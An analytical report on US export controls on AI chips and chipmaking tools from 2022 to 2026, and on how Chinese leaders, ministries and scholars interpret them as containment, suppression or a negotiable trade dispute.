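# How Chinese Leaders and Experts Interpret US Chip Export Controls

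## What has the United States restricted, and what does it say the controls are for?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to supply China with the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or the tools for making them, and it often refuses to grant one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules and has revised them repeatedly. American officials describe the policy as a narrow precaution against military use. Chinese leaders, state media and scholars have interpreted it in three main ways: as containment, meaning a strategy to stop China's power from growing; as a push towards self-reliance, the long-standing goal of making critical technology at home; and as a dispute that the two governments can manage. Beijing's response depends partly on which interpretation it accepts, and a government that mistakes a rival's precaution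 for an attack may respond in ways that make both sides less safe.

### What the controlled products do

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. To train an AI model, developers run huge amounts of text or other data through it and gradually adjust its billions of internal numbers. Because the arithmetic is repetitive, they can divide it among thousands of chips that work together for weeks or months. A developer with weaker chips can use more of them, but this takes more electricity and time, and the extra chips have to be linked together. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, depends less on raw computing power and more on memory than training does.

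High-bandwidth memory serves both purposes. Manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stack beside the processor, so that data arrive fast enough to keep it busy. Before anyone makes a chip, engineers use design software to lay out and test its billions of tiny switches. Lithography machines then project the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon, and other machines deposit and etch away thin layers of material. Much of the best chipmaking equipment comes from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies. By restricting this equipment, Washington can limit China's own chip production as well as its purchases.

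### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, the Washington think tank CSIS called the US rules of 7 October 2022 a reversal of 25 years of policy. Earlier controls had depended on whether the buyer was a prohibited company or the product had a military use, whereas these applied to China as a whole. Earlier controls had also let Chinese industry advance as long as it stayed behind the leaders. The new rules reduced what China's best chipmakers could already do, and CSIS judged that they set several of these companies back by years.

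Washington set its equipment limits by manufacturing generation. According to American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, it required licences for tools used to make processors at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer technology), storage memory with 128 layers, and working memory at 18 nanometres. The rules also covered people, so American toolmakers had to pull their US staff out of China's leading chip factories. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and consultant, objects to the processor threshold, pointing out that nobody in the industry considered 16 or 14 nanometres advanced in 2022, when the leading producers had already reached 7 and 5.

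Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the 2022 limits. On 17 October 2023 the bureau tightened the limits to catch the redesigned chips and began controlling some older lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has much less computing power but strong memory, making it well suited to inference but poorly suited to training large models. Another round of rules on 2 December 2024 extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of equipment. Washington also kept adding names to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to. Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese additions since 2022.

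In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for licensing AI chips. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it was never enforced. The same year, Washington imposed controls on chip-design software, then withdrew them during trade talks with Beijing. On 29 September 2025, it issued the 50 percent rule, also known as the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Triolo writes that Washington had suspended this rule by early 2026.

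The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in a country such as Malaysia. The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 closed this route. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

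The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China is on the embargo list, which includes more than 20 countries according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach it.

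Most of the duties fall on data centres, which must identify their customers and those customers' owners. A centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster warns operators that the bureau will add up the capacity of linked sites. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

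The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if they report regularly. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

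### The American account

American officials most often described the policy as "small yard, high fence", a phrase older than the policy itself. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, recommended the approach to Congress in 2019, in testimony published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Sacks borrowed the phrase from Robert Gates, US defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, and took it to mean being selective about which technologies are vital to national security. The yard is the set of restricted technologies, the fence is the strictness of the restrictions, and trade in other technologies continues.

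Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase official in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration’s National Security Strategy* (2022), delivered on 12 October, five days after the first rules. He noted that think tanks had discussed the idea for years and added, "We are now implementing it." He said the restrictions rested on "straightforward national security concerns" because the technologies were used in weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance.

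Sullivan had described the aim more broadly a month earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to a technology summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Sullivan said the United States had previously aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, an approach he called a "sliding scale". He argued that this was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as the most advanced processors and memory. He also concluded from the technology restrictions imposed on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine that export controls could be used not only for prevention but also to harm adversaries and weaken their forces over time.

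Triolo calls the two autumn speeches together a "Sullivan Doctrine" and argues that they made the scope of the controls enormous from the start, since Sullivan also named biotechnology and clean energy as fields where leadership was a national security imperative. This slightly overstates what Sullivan said in September. He listed those fields as places for America to invest and lead, but called for the largest possible lead in certain foundational technologies, with chips as the example. Still, the largest possible lead is a relative aim, and a country can pursue it by slowing its rivals as well as by advancing faster itself.

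Sullivan answered that suspicion directly in a speech on 27 April 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). He said the measures were tailored and were not a "technology blockade", the term Beijing was using. He held to this position until the end of the administration. In October 2024, he told an audience at the Brookings Institution that the fence was high, "as it should be", but that returning to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals would be a mistake, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024).

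Critics in Washington doubted that the controls could be both narrow and strict. Geoffrey Gertz argued in CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) that the administration wanted a fundamental shift in the technology contest without upsetting the world economy, and was achieving neither. Part of the difficulty is that the same chip can train a model for a weapons laboratory or a shopping site, so a control with a military purpose mostly affects civilian firms. Similarly, the bureau justifies the 2026 rule by the danger that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the rule requires a licence based on where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it rents, with no need to show any military connection.

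Under President Trump, the government has given more reasons for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) cites national security ("super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence"). But in July 2025, when the administration reversed a three-month-old ban on sales of the H20, officials said that the ban had been meant as negotiating leverage from the start. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that this was the first time anyone had said so, and that it was hard to reconcile with an earlier assurance by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Washington would not trade chips for rare earths, the metals whose export China had restricted. Trump has since made a similar remark. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access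 to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026), published the day the bureau issued the remote-access rule, reports his suggestion that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have sought to avoid a "blow up" with China by delaying curbs on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips.

### A fixed limit or a rising one

Much of the American argument is about whether the performance limit on chips sold to China should stay fixed or rise as chips improve. A fixed limit produces a growing gap between the world's best chip and the best one China may buy. Suppose the world's best chip doubles in power every two years and Washington lets China buy chips up to half as powerful as today's best. If the limit stays fixed, the best chip will be four times as powerful as the permitted one after two years and eight times after four. If the limit rises in step with the best chip, the ratio stays at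 two.

The Biden administration chose a fixed limit, which Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place". In 2022, CSIS understood the aim as keeping China, as far as possible, from ever reaching certain levels of performance. The administration tightened its rules in October 2023 and December 2024.

The Trump administration has leaned towards a limit on chips that rises with what Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can supply. The sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned kept China a set distance behind the American frontier. Supporters of the newer approach argue that once Huawei's products pass a fixed limit, the limit only helps Huawei capture the Chinese market, so Nvidia should be free to offer something better. Lutnick said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Rhodium objects that if better Chinese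 chips cause Washington to relax its limits, Beijing has one more reason to fund them.

Neither administration fits its label perfectly. Rhodium found that the Trump administration pursued both approaches at once in 2025. It expected the administration to keep the limits on chipmaking equipment while easing those on chips. The same government's remote-access rule also tightens the controls.

### The Chinese vocabulary

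The Chinese version of "small yard, high fence" is *xiaoyuan gaoqiang* (小院高墙), which appears in a University of Hong Kong glossary, HKU's *small yard, high fence 小院高牆*. Its last character means "wall", which is more forbidding than a fence. Another phrase, *ka bozi* (卡脖子), a hand on the neck, describes a technology that China needs and others can withhold, such as the products inside the yard. It is translated into English as "chokepoint" or "stranglehold". The worry predates the 2022 rules. CSIS reports that the science ministry's newspaper ran a series of articles on 35 such technologies in 2018.

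Three further words describe American intentions, and some are more serious accusations than others. *Ezhi* (遏制), containment, is the most serious. It is the standard Chinese term for American Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union, and people who apply it to the chip controls are claiming that the target is China's rise itself. *Weidu* (围堵), encirclement, literally to surround and block, refers to lining up other countries around China, as Washington did when it pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their chipmaking tools. *Daya* (打压), suppression, literally to strike and press down, is the broadest and most common of the three. It can refer to the treatment of a single company and need not imply a grand strategy.

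The difference matters for negotiation. Beijing can demand an end to the suppression of a company and still bargain over the terms, but there is much less to bargain over if the other side's goal is to stop China from growing. However, the ranking is based on the words' meanings, and there is no official scale. Chinese speakers often use all three words in a single phrase, so one word in one speech is weak evidence of how the speaker interprets American policy.

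## What have China's leaders and ministries said about the controls?

Chinese President and Communist Party General Secretary Xi Jinping has accused the United States of containment several times since the first rules of October 2022. The ministries that responded to new American measures in 2026 used milder language, and one asked for talks. The Chinese government signals how much weight a public statement carries through the speaker's rank and the form of the text.

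### Whose words count

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Godwin and Miller derived this grading from the wording of Beijing's warnings in past crises, mostly ones in which China used or threatened military force. They found three parallel scales, one each for leaders, ministries and the party's main newspaper.

The general secretary, the president and the premier rank highest among China's leaders, followed by the vice-premiers and other members of the Politburo, the party's leading committee, then ministers, then provincial chiefs. The party expects all of them to express an agreed position, so a remark by any senior leader normally reflects a consensus. Godwin and Miller trust a leader's words most when Chinese state media publish them, in Chinese or in translation, because officials have vetted the text. They advise more caution with remarks that appear only in the foreign press.

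A formal statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks anything the foreign ministry issues by itself. A foreign ministry statement ranks next, followed by a statement from the ministry's spokesperson. Answers at the ministry's routine press conferences rank lowest, and Beijing may give one only to put its position on record.

*People's Daily* is the only newspaper that speaks for the party's Central Committee, and it does so only in certain formats, mainly editorials and, a step lower in authority, articles signed "commentator". Most of its other articles don't have this authority, and neither do commentaries from Xinhua, the state news agency, unless Xinhua labels them as authorised. *Global Times*, a combative tabloid from the *People's Daily* group, is useful mainly when it reprints an official text.

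These hierarchies don't include scholars. Godwin and Miller count think tanks among the growing number of bodies that try to influence Chinese foreign policy, but think tanks don't announce it. A researcher at a state-linked institute may know what officials are thinking, while a university professor may speak only for themselves. Their writing is good evidence of the arguments circulating in China but weak evidence of what the government has decided.

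Beijing escalates by issuing warnings from more authoritative sources and in sharper language. In July 1978, local Chinese officials protested to Vietnam about incidents on the border. By November the foreign ministry itself was protesting and *People's Daily* was running editorials. On 25 December the paper warned Hanoi, "Don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance." Chinese troops attacked on 17 February 1979, and Beijing issued a government statement the same day. Godwin and Miller list the stock phrases that marked such escalations, from milder ones such as "playing with fire", through "cannot stand idly by", to "if we are attacked, we will certainly counterattack".

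This scheme needs care when applied to chips, because Godwin and Miller were looking for signs of war and nobody has shown that the same phrases predict retaliation in trade. Their ladders also leave out the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which responds to American export rules and runs China's own export controls. By analogy, an answer from its spokesperson belongs near the bottom, at about the same level as one from the foreign ministry's spokesperson. But MOFCOM can impose countermeasures itself, so its threats may matter more than their rank suggests.

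### Xi in March 2023

Xi was cautious at first. *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) reports that he warned party leaders in October 2022 that "external attempts to suppress and contain China" might escalate at any time, without naming a country. When he met President Biden that November, he said that suppression and containment would only strengthen the Chinese people's will, according to the official Chinese summary. Other officials were blunter. In December, Wang Yi, Xi's senior foreign policy official, told an American visitor that Washington must abandon "its unreasonable acts of containment and suppression".

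Xi went further on 6 March 2023, when he spoke to advisers from the private sector during the annual session of China's legislature and its political advisory body. In the Chinese account published by state television, CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), Xi says that Western countries led by the United States had carried out all-round containment, encirclement and suppression (遏制、围堵、打压) against China, which had brought severe challenges of a kind the country had never faced before.

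Xi did not mention chips or export rules in this passage, although the sentence is often quoted as his verdict on the chip controls. He was reviewing the five years since the 2017 party congress, a period that began well before the October 2022 controls, and in the next sentence he cited the pandemic and the slowing economy as further difficulties. He advised the people in the room to stay calm, unite and "dare to struggle" (敢于斗争), but made no threats against Washington and asked nothing of it. He also asked capable private companies to innovate more and do more to make China self-reliant in technology.

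The official English translation, which accompanies the Chinese text, leaves out the accusation. In it, Xi calls the past five years "truly momentous and remarkable" and goes straight on to economic growth of 5.2 percent a year. Officials evidently meant the accusation for Chinese readers. Wong and colleagues suggest that Xi made it partly because business owners had suffered under strict pandemic rules and a campaign against technology companies, and pointing to Washington could direct some of the blame away from his own policies.

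That may explain the timing, but Xi could still have been sincere. McDonald (2023) reported in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy* that Shi Yinhong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, found the delivery dramatic but thought that "the essence of what they said is China's long-term stance". Shi listed the addition of more Chinese companies to export blacklists as one of several grievances, alongside American weapons sales to Taiwan and criticism of Beijing over Ukraine. He was also commenting on remarks by Qin Gang, then foreign minister. It was Qin, two levels below Xi, who explicitly warned the day after Xi's speech of possible "conflict and confrontation" if Washington did not change course. The US State Department answered that its policy was "not about containing China".

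### Xi to Biden, 2023 and 2024

Xi tied the accusation of containment to export controls when he met Biden near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, four weeks after Washington had tightened the chip rules. In the English account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi complains of export controls, investment screening and sanctions, and calls the stifling of Chinese technology "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development". The Chinese version, by the Xinhua reporters Liu and Tan, says more directly that to suppress (打压) Chinese technology is to contain (遏制) China's high-quality development. Xi thus turned the charge of suppression into the graver charge of containment. He argued that high-quality development depends on technology, so by his reasoning holding back Chinese technology also holds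 back China, whatever Washington says about its motives.

In the same account, Biden denies wanting to contain or suppress China's development. Beijing thus published his denial in English while still making the accusation. ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* compared the two governments' summaries of the meeting and noted that Biden had said the technology limits would continue because security required them, a justification Xi did not accept. Unlike in March, Xi made specific requests, asking Washington to lift its unilateral sanctions and treat Chinese companies fairly. In a speech to a business audience in San Francisco the same week, printed by Fujian Daily (2023), he said the Asia-Pacific had grown through openness and not through "small yard, high fence" policies, though he did not link the phrase to any country.

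The two presidents next spoke by telephone on 2 April 2024. According to the bilingual account posted by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024), Xi said that the American lists of sanctioned Chinese companies kept getting longer, and that this was "not 'de-risking,' but creating risks". The Biden administration used "de-risking" to mean reducing dependence on China without cutting off trade. Xi added that China's door would always be open if Washington wanted cooperation, but that China was "not going to sit back and watch" if Washington was determined to hold down its high-tech development.

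Xi's closing phrase in 2024 (不会坐视不管) probably meant that Beijing would retaliate by economic means, though he gave no details. The phrase is close to "cannot stand idly by", which Godwin and Miller list among the warnings of force, but it would be a mistake to read it as a military threat here. Beijing raises the level and sharpness of its warnings step by step before using force, and this was a single remark in a call that both governments described as an effort to keep relations steady. Even when China's president used the phrase about Taiwanese independence in 1991, Godwin and Miller judged that year's warnings to be political, with no suggestion of military action.

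Biden told Xi that the United States would keep acting to stop advanced US technology from undermining the country's security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment", according to the White House summary in Hong Kong Free Press' *Phone call sees Joe Biden and Xi Jinping clash* (2024). The Chinese account omits this statement and reports only Biden's assurances.

Xi and Biden met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump's election victory. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents Xi's remarks as lessons from the previous four years. The first was that "containing China is unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail". Another was that the United States damages trust when it says one thing and does another, which is how Beijing interprets repeated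 American denials alongside repeated new rules. Xi also named four red lines that Washington must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's "development right".

The list of red lines was a more formal warning than any in the earlier meetings. Wang Yi had already used it with the American secretary of state, but Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* judged that Xi's use of it was probably the first between presidents, and that Beijing might be setting ground rules for Trump. Xi did not say what would happen if Washington crossed a line, or that chip rules crossed one. Washington issued its next major round of chip controls sixteen days later.

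PBS's *Biden meets with China's Xi for final time* reports that Xi said on camera that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fence", and considers the message plainly meant for Trump. Xi also offered to work with the incoming administration to "expand cooperation, and manage differences", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024).

The English versions are an unreliable guide to how often Xi spoke of containment. Someone who read only the English would miss Xi's harshest sentence of 2023. In the English version of the April 2024 call, Xi objects to Washington "containing" China's high-tech development, but the Chinese uses the milder *daya* (suppression). A few lines later, Biden denies *ezhi* (containment) in the Chinese version, which becomes the softer "curtail" in English. In the English version of the Lima text, Xi warns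 against using national security as a pretext to "constrain and contain" other countries. The Chinese version by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang again uses *daya* there, though Xi does use *ezhi* elsewhere in the same text.

### The ministries in 2026

On 4 June 2026, a reporter asked MOFCOM about a US move to close what Washington called loopholes in the chip rules. Spokesperson He Yongqian replied at a regular briefing that the United States had "repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security", harming Chinese companies and disrupting semiconductor supply chains. The spokesperson made no threats but urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices" and end discriminatory measures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

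Five months later, the foreign ministry said even less. On 11 November, after members of Congress again called for tighter limits on chips, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a Reuters question with one sentence, saying that China's position on American chip exports to China was consistent. Yicai reported his answer in *美官员呼吁收紧对中国获取先进AI芯片的限制，外交部回应* (2026).

The US Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, and Guo's answer the next day was longer and angrier. In the Chinese text, published in Yicai's *外交部：美国横加干涉中国同其他国家开展正常贸易与科技合作，是典型的经济胁迫* (2026), he said Washington was stretching the idea of national security, interfering in China's normal trade with other countries and unreasonably suppressing China's high-tech industries. He called this "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law outside America, and said it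 went against understandings the two sides had reached. According to Xinhua's English report, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he said China would take "necessary" steps to protect its rights and interests.

National Business Daily published MOFCOM's response that evening in *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson also accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and interfering in trade with other countries, and said China was "strongly dissatisfied" and "firmly opposed". Guo had mentioned understandings between the two sides, but MOFCOM said the rule departed from the important consensus of the two heads of state. The spokesperson hoped Washington would return to settling differences through consultation. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*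 (2026) reports the spokesperson's warning that China would take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way".

The Chinese texts of November 2026 differ from Xi's speech of March 2023 on almost every point.

| | Xi, 6 March 2023 | Foreign ministry, 17 November 2026 | MOFCOM, 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge against the US | Containment, encirclement and suppression | Suppression; economic coercion | Abuse of export controls; neither containment nor suppression |
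| Who is blamed | Western countries led by the US | The US | The US |
| What is threatened | Nothing | "Necessary measures" | Countermeasures, if the US persists |
| Way out offered | None | None stated | Return to consultation |

Neither ministry used the word "containment." Foreign ministry spokespeople were using the term regularly by 2023, as Wong and colleagues noted, so the speakers' low rank does not explain its absence. Guo could have said *ezhi* (containment) but chose *daya* (suppression). MOFCOM used neither word and objected only to what the rule does, which Washington could in principle address by changing the rule.

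Chinese officials also changed how they described other countries. In 2023 Xi described Western governments as joining the campaign against China. In 2026 both ministries presented other countries as fellow victims, saying Washington was disrupting their ordinary business with China. This framing suited the case because the rule singles out five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, and Beijing has good reason to want their governments to object.

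In 2023, Xi described a broad hostile campaign against China and told Chinese companies to work harder, but he did not threaten retaliation. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) made the milder charge that Washington was misusing export rules, and promised to retaliate unless it relented. Unlike Xi's accusation, MOFCOM's threat was a negotiating move.

It is less clear how seriously to take MOFCOM's threat. "Countermeasures" is more definite than Guo's "necessary measures", and MOFCOM's promise to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests sounds weightier than Guo's reference to rights and interests. But much of the wording is standard. When Trump signed the annual US defence law in December 2025, Guo said that China was strongly dissatisfied and firmly opposed, asked Washington to honour the leaders' consensus, and promised resolute measures if it went its own way (Wu,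 2025, *美国“2026财年国防授权法案”渲染“中国威胁”,外交部:强烈不满,坚决反对*). MOFCOM used nearly the same template eleven months later. The accusation of coercion also had a precedent, since the foreign ministry had urged Washington to stop "technological coercion" in a dispute over AI companies' intellectual property (Xinhua, 2026, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*).

MOFCOM set no deadline and did not say what would count as persisting. The rule's 90-day grace period for existing data centres gave both governments some time to bargain before it took full effect.

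### Rules, audiences and summits

The severity of the rules does not reliably predict how harshly Beijing describes American intentions. The October 2022 rules broke sharply with earlier policy, yet Xi named no country when he warned of containment that month. He named the United States five months later, when there was no comparable new chip rule.

The ministries seem more likely to threaten retaliation when the US action is more severe. Guo responded to talk in Congress with one sentence on 11 November 2026, but promised measures on 17 November, after Washington had issued a rule. The rule was the main change, since the subject was the same and the approaching Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen should have encouraged restraint. The June reply complicates this, because the Commerce Department had acted then too and MOFCOM made no threat. One possible reason is that the November rule applied to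 Chinese companies' dealings in other countries. Both ministries objected to this in November, but Xinhua's report of the June reply does not mention it. With so few cases, this is only a guess.

The audience matters most for whether Beijing offers a way to resolve the dispute. Xi made no offer to Washington when he spoke to Chinese business owners, but each time he spoke to Biden he accompanied the complaint with a request or an invitation. He used the word "containment" to Biden directly in 2023 and again in Lima, so he does not reserve it for domestic audiences. Audience may also help explain why the two ministries responded differently to the same rule on 17 November. Guo was answering reporters at a daily briefing, where spokespeople often take a combative tone. MOFCOM, which asked for consultation, has to deal with the US Commerce Department afterwards.

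Summits had a limited effect on what Beijing said. Xi accused Washington of containment in 2023 despite a summit, and two ministries promised a response despite the summit due on 19 November 2026. But by late 2026 Beijing had an agreement with Washington to protect. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two presidents have established a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the United States is trying to stop China's rise. MOFCOM could instead accuse Washington of breaking the leaders' consensus, which treats the agreement as real and worth keeping.

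In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two sides to address each other's trade concerns, and they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained open. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs among the things most likely to strain the truce.

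## Why do many Chinese analysts see a strategy of containment?

Chinese scholars often accuse Washington of containment, though neither ministry did so when it responded to the remote-access rule in November 2026. The scholars give reasons that official statements leave out, and most infer Washington's aims from the effects of the controls.

### An "ecosystem war"

Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the think tank of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. She describes American AI policy as an "ecosystem war" (生态战), according to *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), a survey by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne of Chinese writing on chips. An AI ecosystem is the set of chips, software, models and technical standards that developers build on. Developers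 who have learned one company's tools find it hard to switch, so whoever wins them first has a lasting advantage. Li believes Washington wants to lead a global ecosystem that excludes China. She expects a long, high-pressure contest and warns that China "cannot harbor any illusions".

Her institute had made the case in more detail in May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. CICIR's *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) sums up American policy as "opening the source" (开源), or spreading American AI around the world, and "cutting off the flow" (截流), or keeping Chinese AI from spreading. The CICIR team therefore did not see dropping the rule as a concession. The Trump administration and companies led by Nvidia had feared that the rule would damage cooperation with allies and push some countries towards China. In the notice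 that ended it, the Commerce Department also warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules.

Researchers at Renmin University's International Monetary Institute published a similar analysis the same month. According to a summary by Duchâtel and colleagues, they argue that US export policy has shifted towards consolidating American technological dominance, and that export controls have become a tool for suppressing competitors. They advise Beijing to strengthen its own research, court emerging markets and coordinate its countermeasures better with Chinese companies. These steps would make sense for China even if Washington's aims were narrower than the researchers believe.

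### A theory of decline

Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye of Fudan University in Shanghai conclude that Washington has started to run technology policy like a war because it is alarmed at losing its dominance. Their 2025 paper, *Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China*, starts from power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising state draws level with the dominant one. The dominant state may also attack first, while it is still ahead, which scholars call preventive war. In the full Chinese text, Cai and Wang point out that China's economy grew from about 40 percent of the size of America's in 2010 to 64 percent in 2023, and that China now files nearly three times as many patent applications as the United States.

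They then sort American measures using categories from the study of military coercion. Attrition wears down an opponent's resources, as limits on investment and scientific exchange do. Punishment inflicts direct pain, for example by excluding Chinese telecoms companies from the American market. Denial takes away the opponent's means of fighting, and this category includes export controls. Technology alliances fall under risk because they threaten China with isolation.

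This scheme describes the pressure on China well, but it is weak evidence of American intentions. Cai and Wang take the motive from theory before examining any rules, and they categorise measures by their effects on China, so a government that only wanted to keep AI out of Chinese weapons would also be classed as practising denial.

### The comparison with Japan

In a January 2025 article summarised by Duchâtel and colleagues, Xiao Junpeng of China Foreign Affairs University and Zhang Ting of CICIR see similarities between the controls on China and US pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. After Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, the US government pressed Japan into a 1986 agreement to stop selling chips too cheaply and open its market to foreign ones. But Xiao and Zhang argue that American chip companies lobbied for the pressure on Japan, whereas the US government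 now leads and overrides its companies' commercial interests in China to preserve technological dominance and protect national sovereignty.

The similarity between the Japanese and Chinese cases supports the containment reading better than the difference does. Washington acted against Japan's chip industry in the 1980s even though Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil, so it evidently did not need a military threat to do so. But Washington wanted Japan to buy more American chips, whereas it now limits which ones China may buy. A government that makes its own companies give up sales presumably wants something other than profit. That could be technological dominance, as Xiao and Zhang believe, but military security would explain the limits equally well.

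### From the rules to the motive

The wider argument that Washington is trying to contain China rests on four observations: the rules cover the whole country, they keep spreading to new technologies, they reach into other countries, and Washington seems to relax them only for tactical reasons. These observations are largely correct, but each is evidence of containment only if it would be less likely under some other aim.

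A rule's very broad effect may be weak evidence of its purpose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone at first thinks containment and military denial are equally likely to be the US government's aim. If a government bent on containment would write country-wide rules 90 percent of the time, and one concerned only with military uses would do so 80 percent of the time, seeing such rules should raise the probability of containment only from 50 to 53 percent.

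#### A whole country

Chinese critics argue that a policy aimed at the Chinese military would restrict only the military and its suppliers. Cai and Wang say that Washington has stretched the definition of national security to cover potential competitors, and now controls exports of civilian and even non-sensitive technology. They cite Huawei's MateBook X Pro, a laptop with an Intel chip that had AI features. After Huawei released it in 2024, Washington revoked the licences that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to the company.

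The American reply is that the same technologies have civilian and military uses. Bown and Wang (2024) note that chips go into toasters and microwaves as well as advanced weapons and AI. Matthew Axelrod, then the US official in charge of export enforcement, made the case with the history of flight simulators in a speech available in Chinese translation, *在国际事务学会2022年秋季高级会议上的讲话* (Axelrod, 2022). Edwin Link developed the first simulator in the 1920s, and by the end of the Second World War half a million American airmen had trained on his machines. But in the years before the war, the United States had allowed hundreds of the simulators to go to Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union.

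A licence that depends on the buyer's identity is also easy to evade, because a civilian company can pass on a chip or rent it out. American officials suspect that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, makes this more likely. A government worried about military AI would therefore probably choose country-wide rules, and so would one trying to contain China.

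This explanation fits the Huawei laptop case less well, because a laptop processor is of little use for training a military model. The case suggests that Washington wanted to weaken Huawei, which supports the charge of suppression (*daya*) but not that of containment.

#### A growing yard

In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai describes how the "small yard" of US controls kept expanding. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration looked at what limits a country's AI capability and controlled each step in turn, from chips to tools, memory and software. The 2026 rule on rented computing power expanded the controls again.

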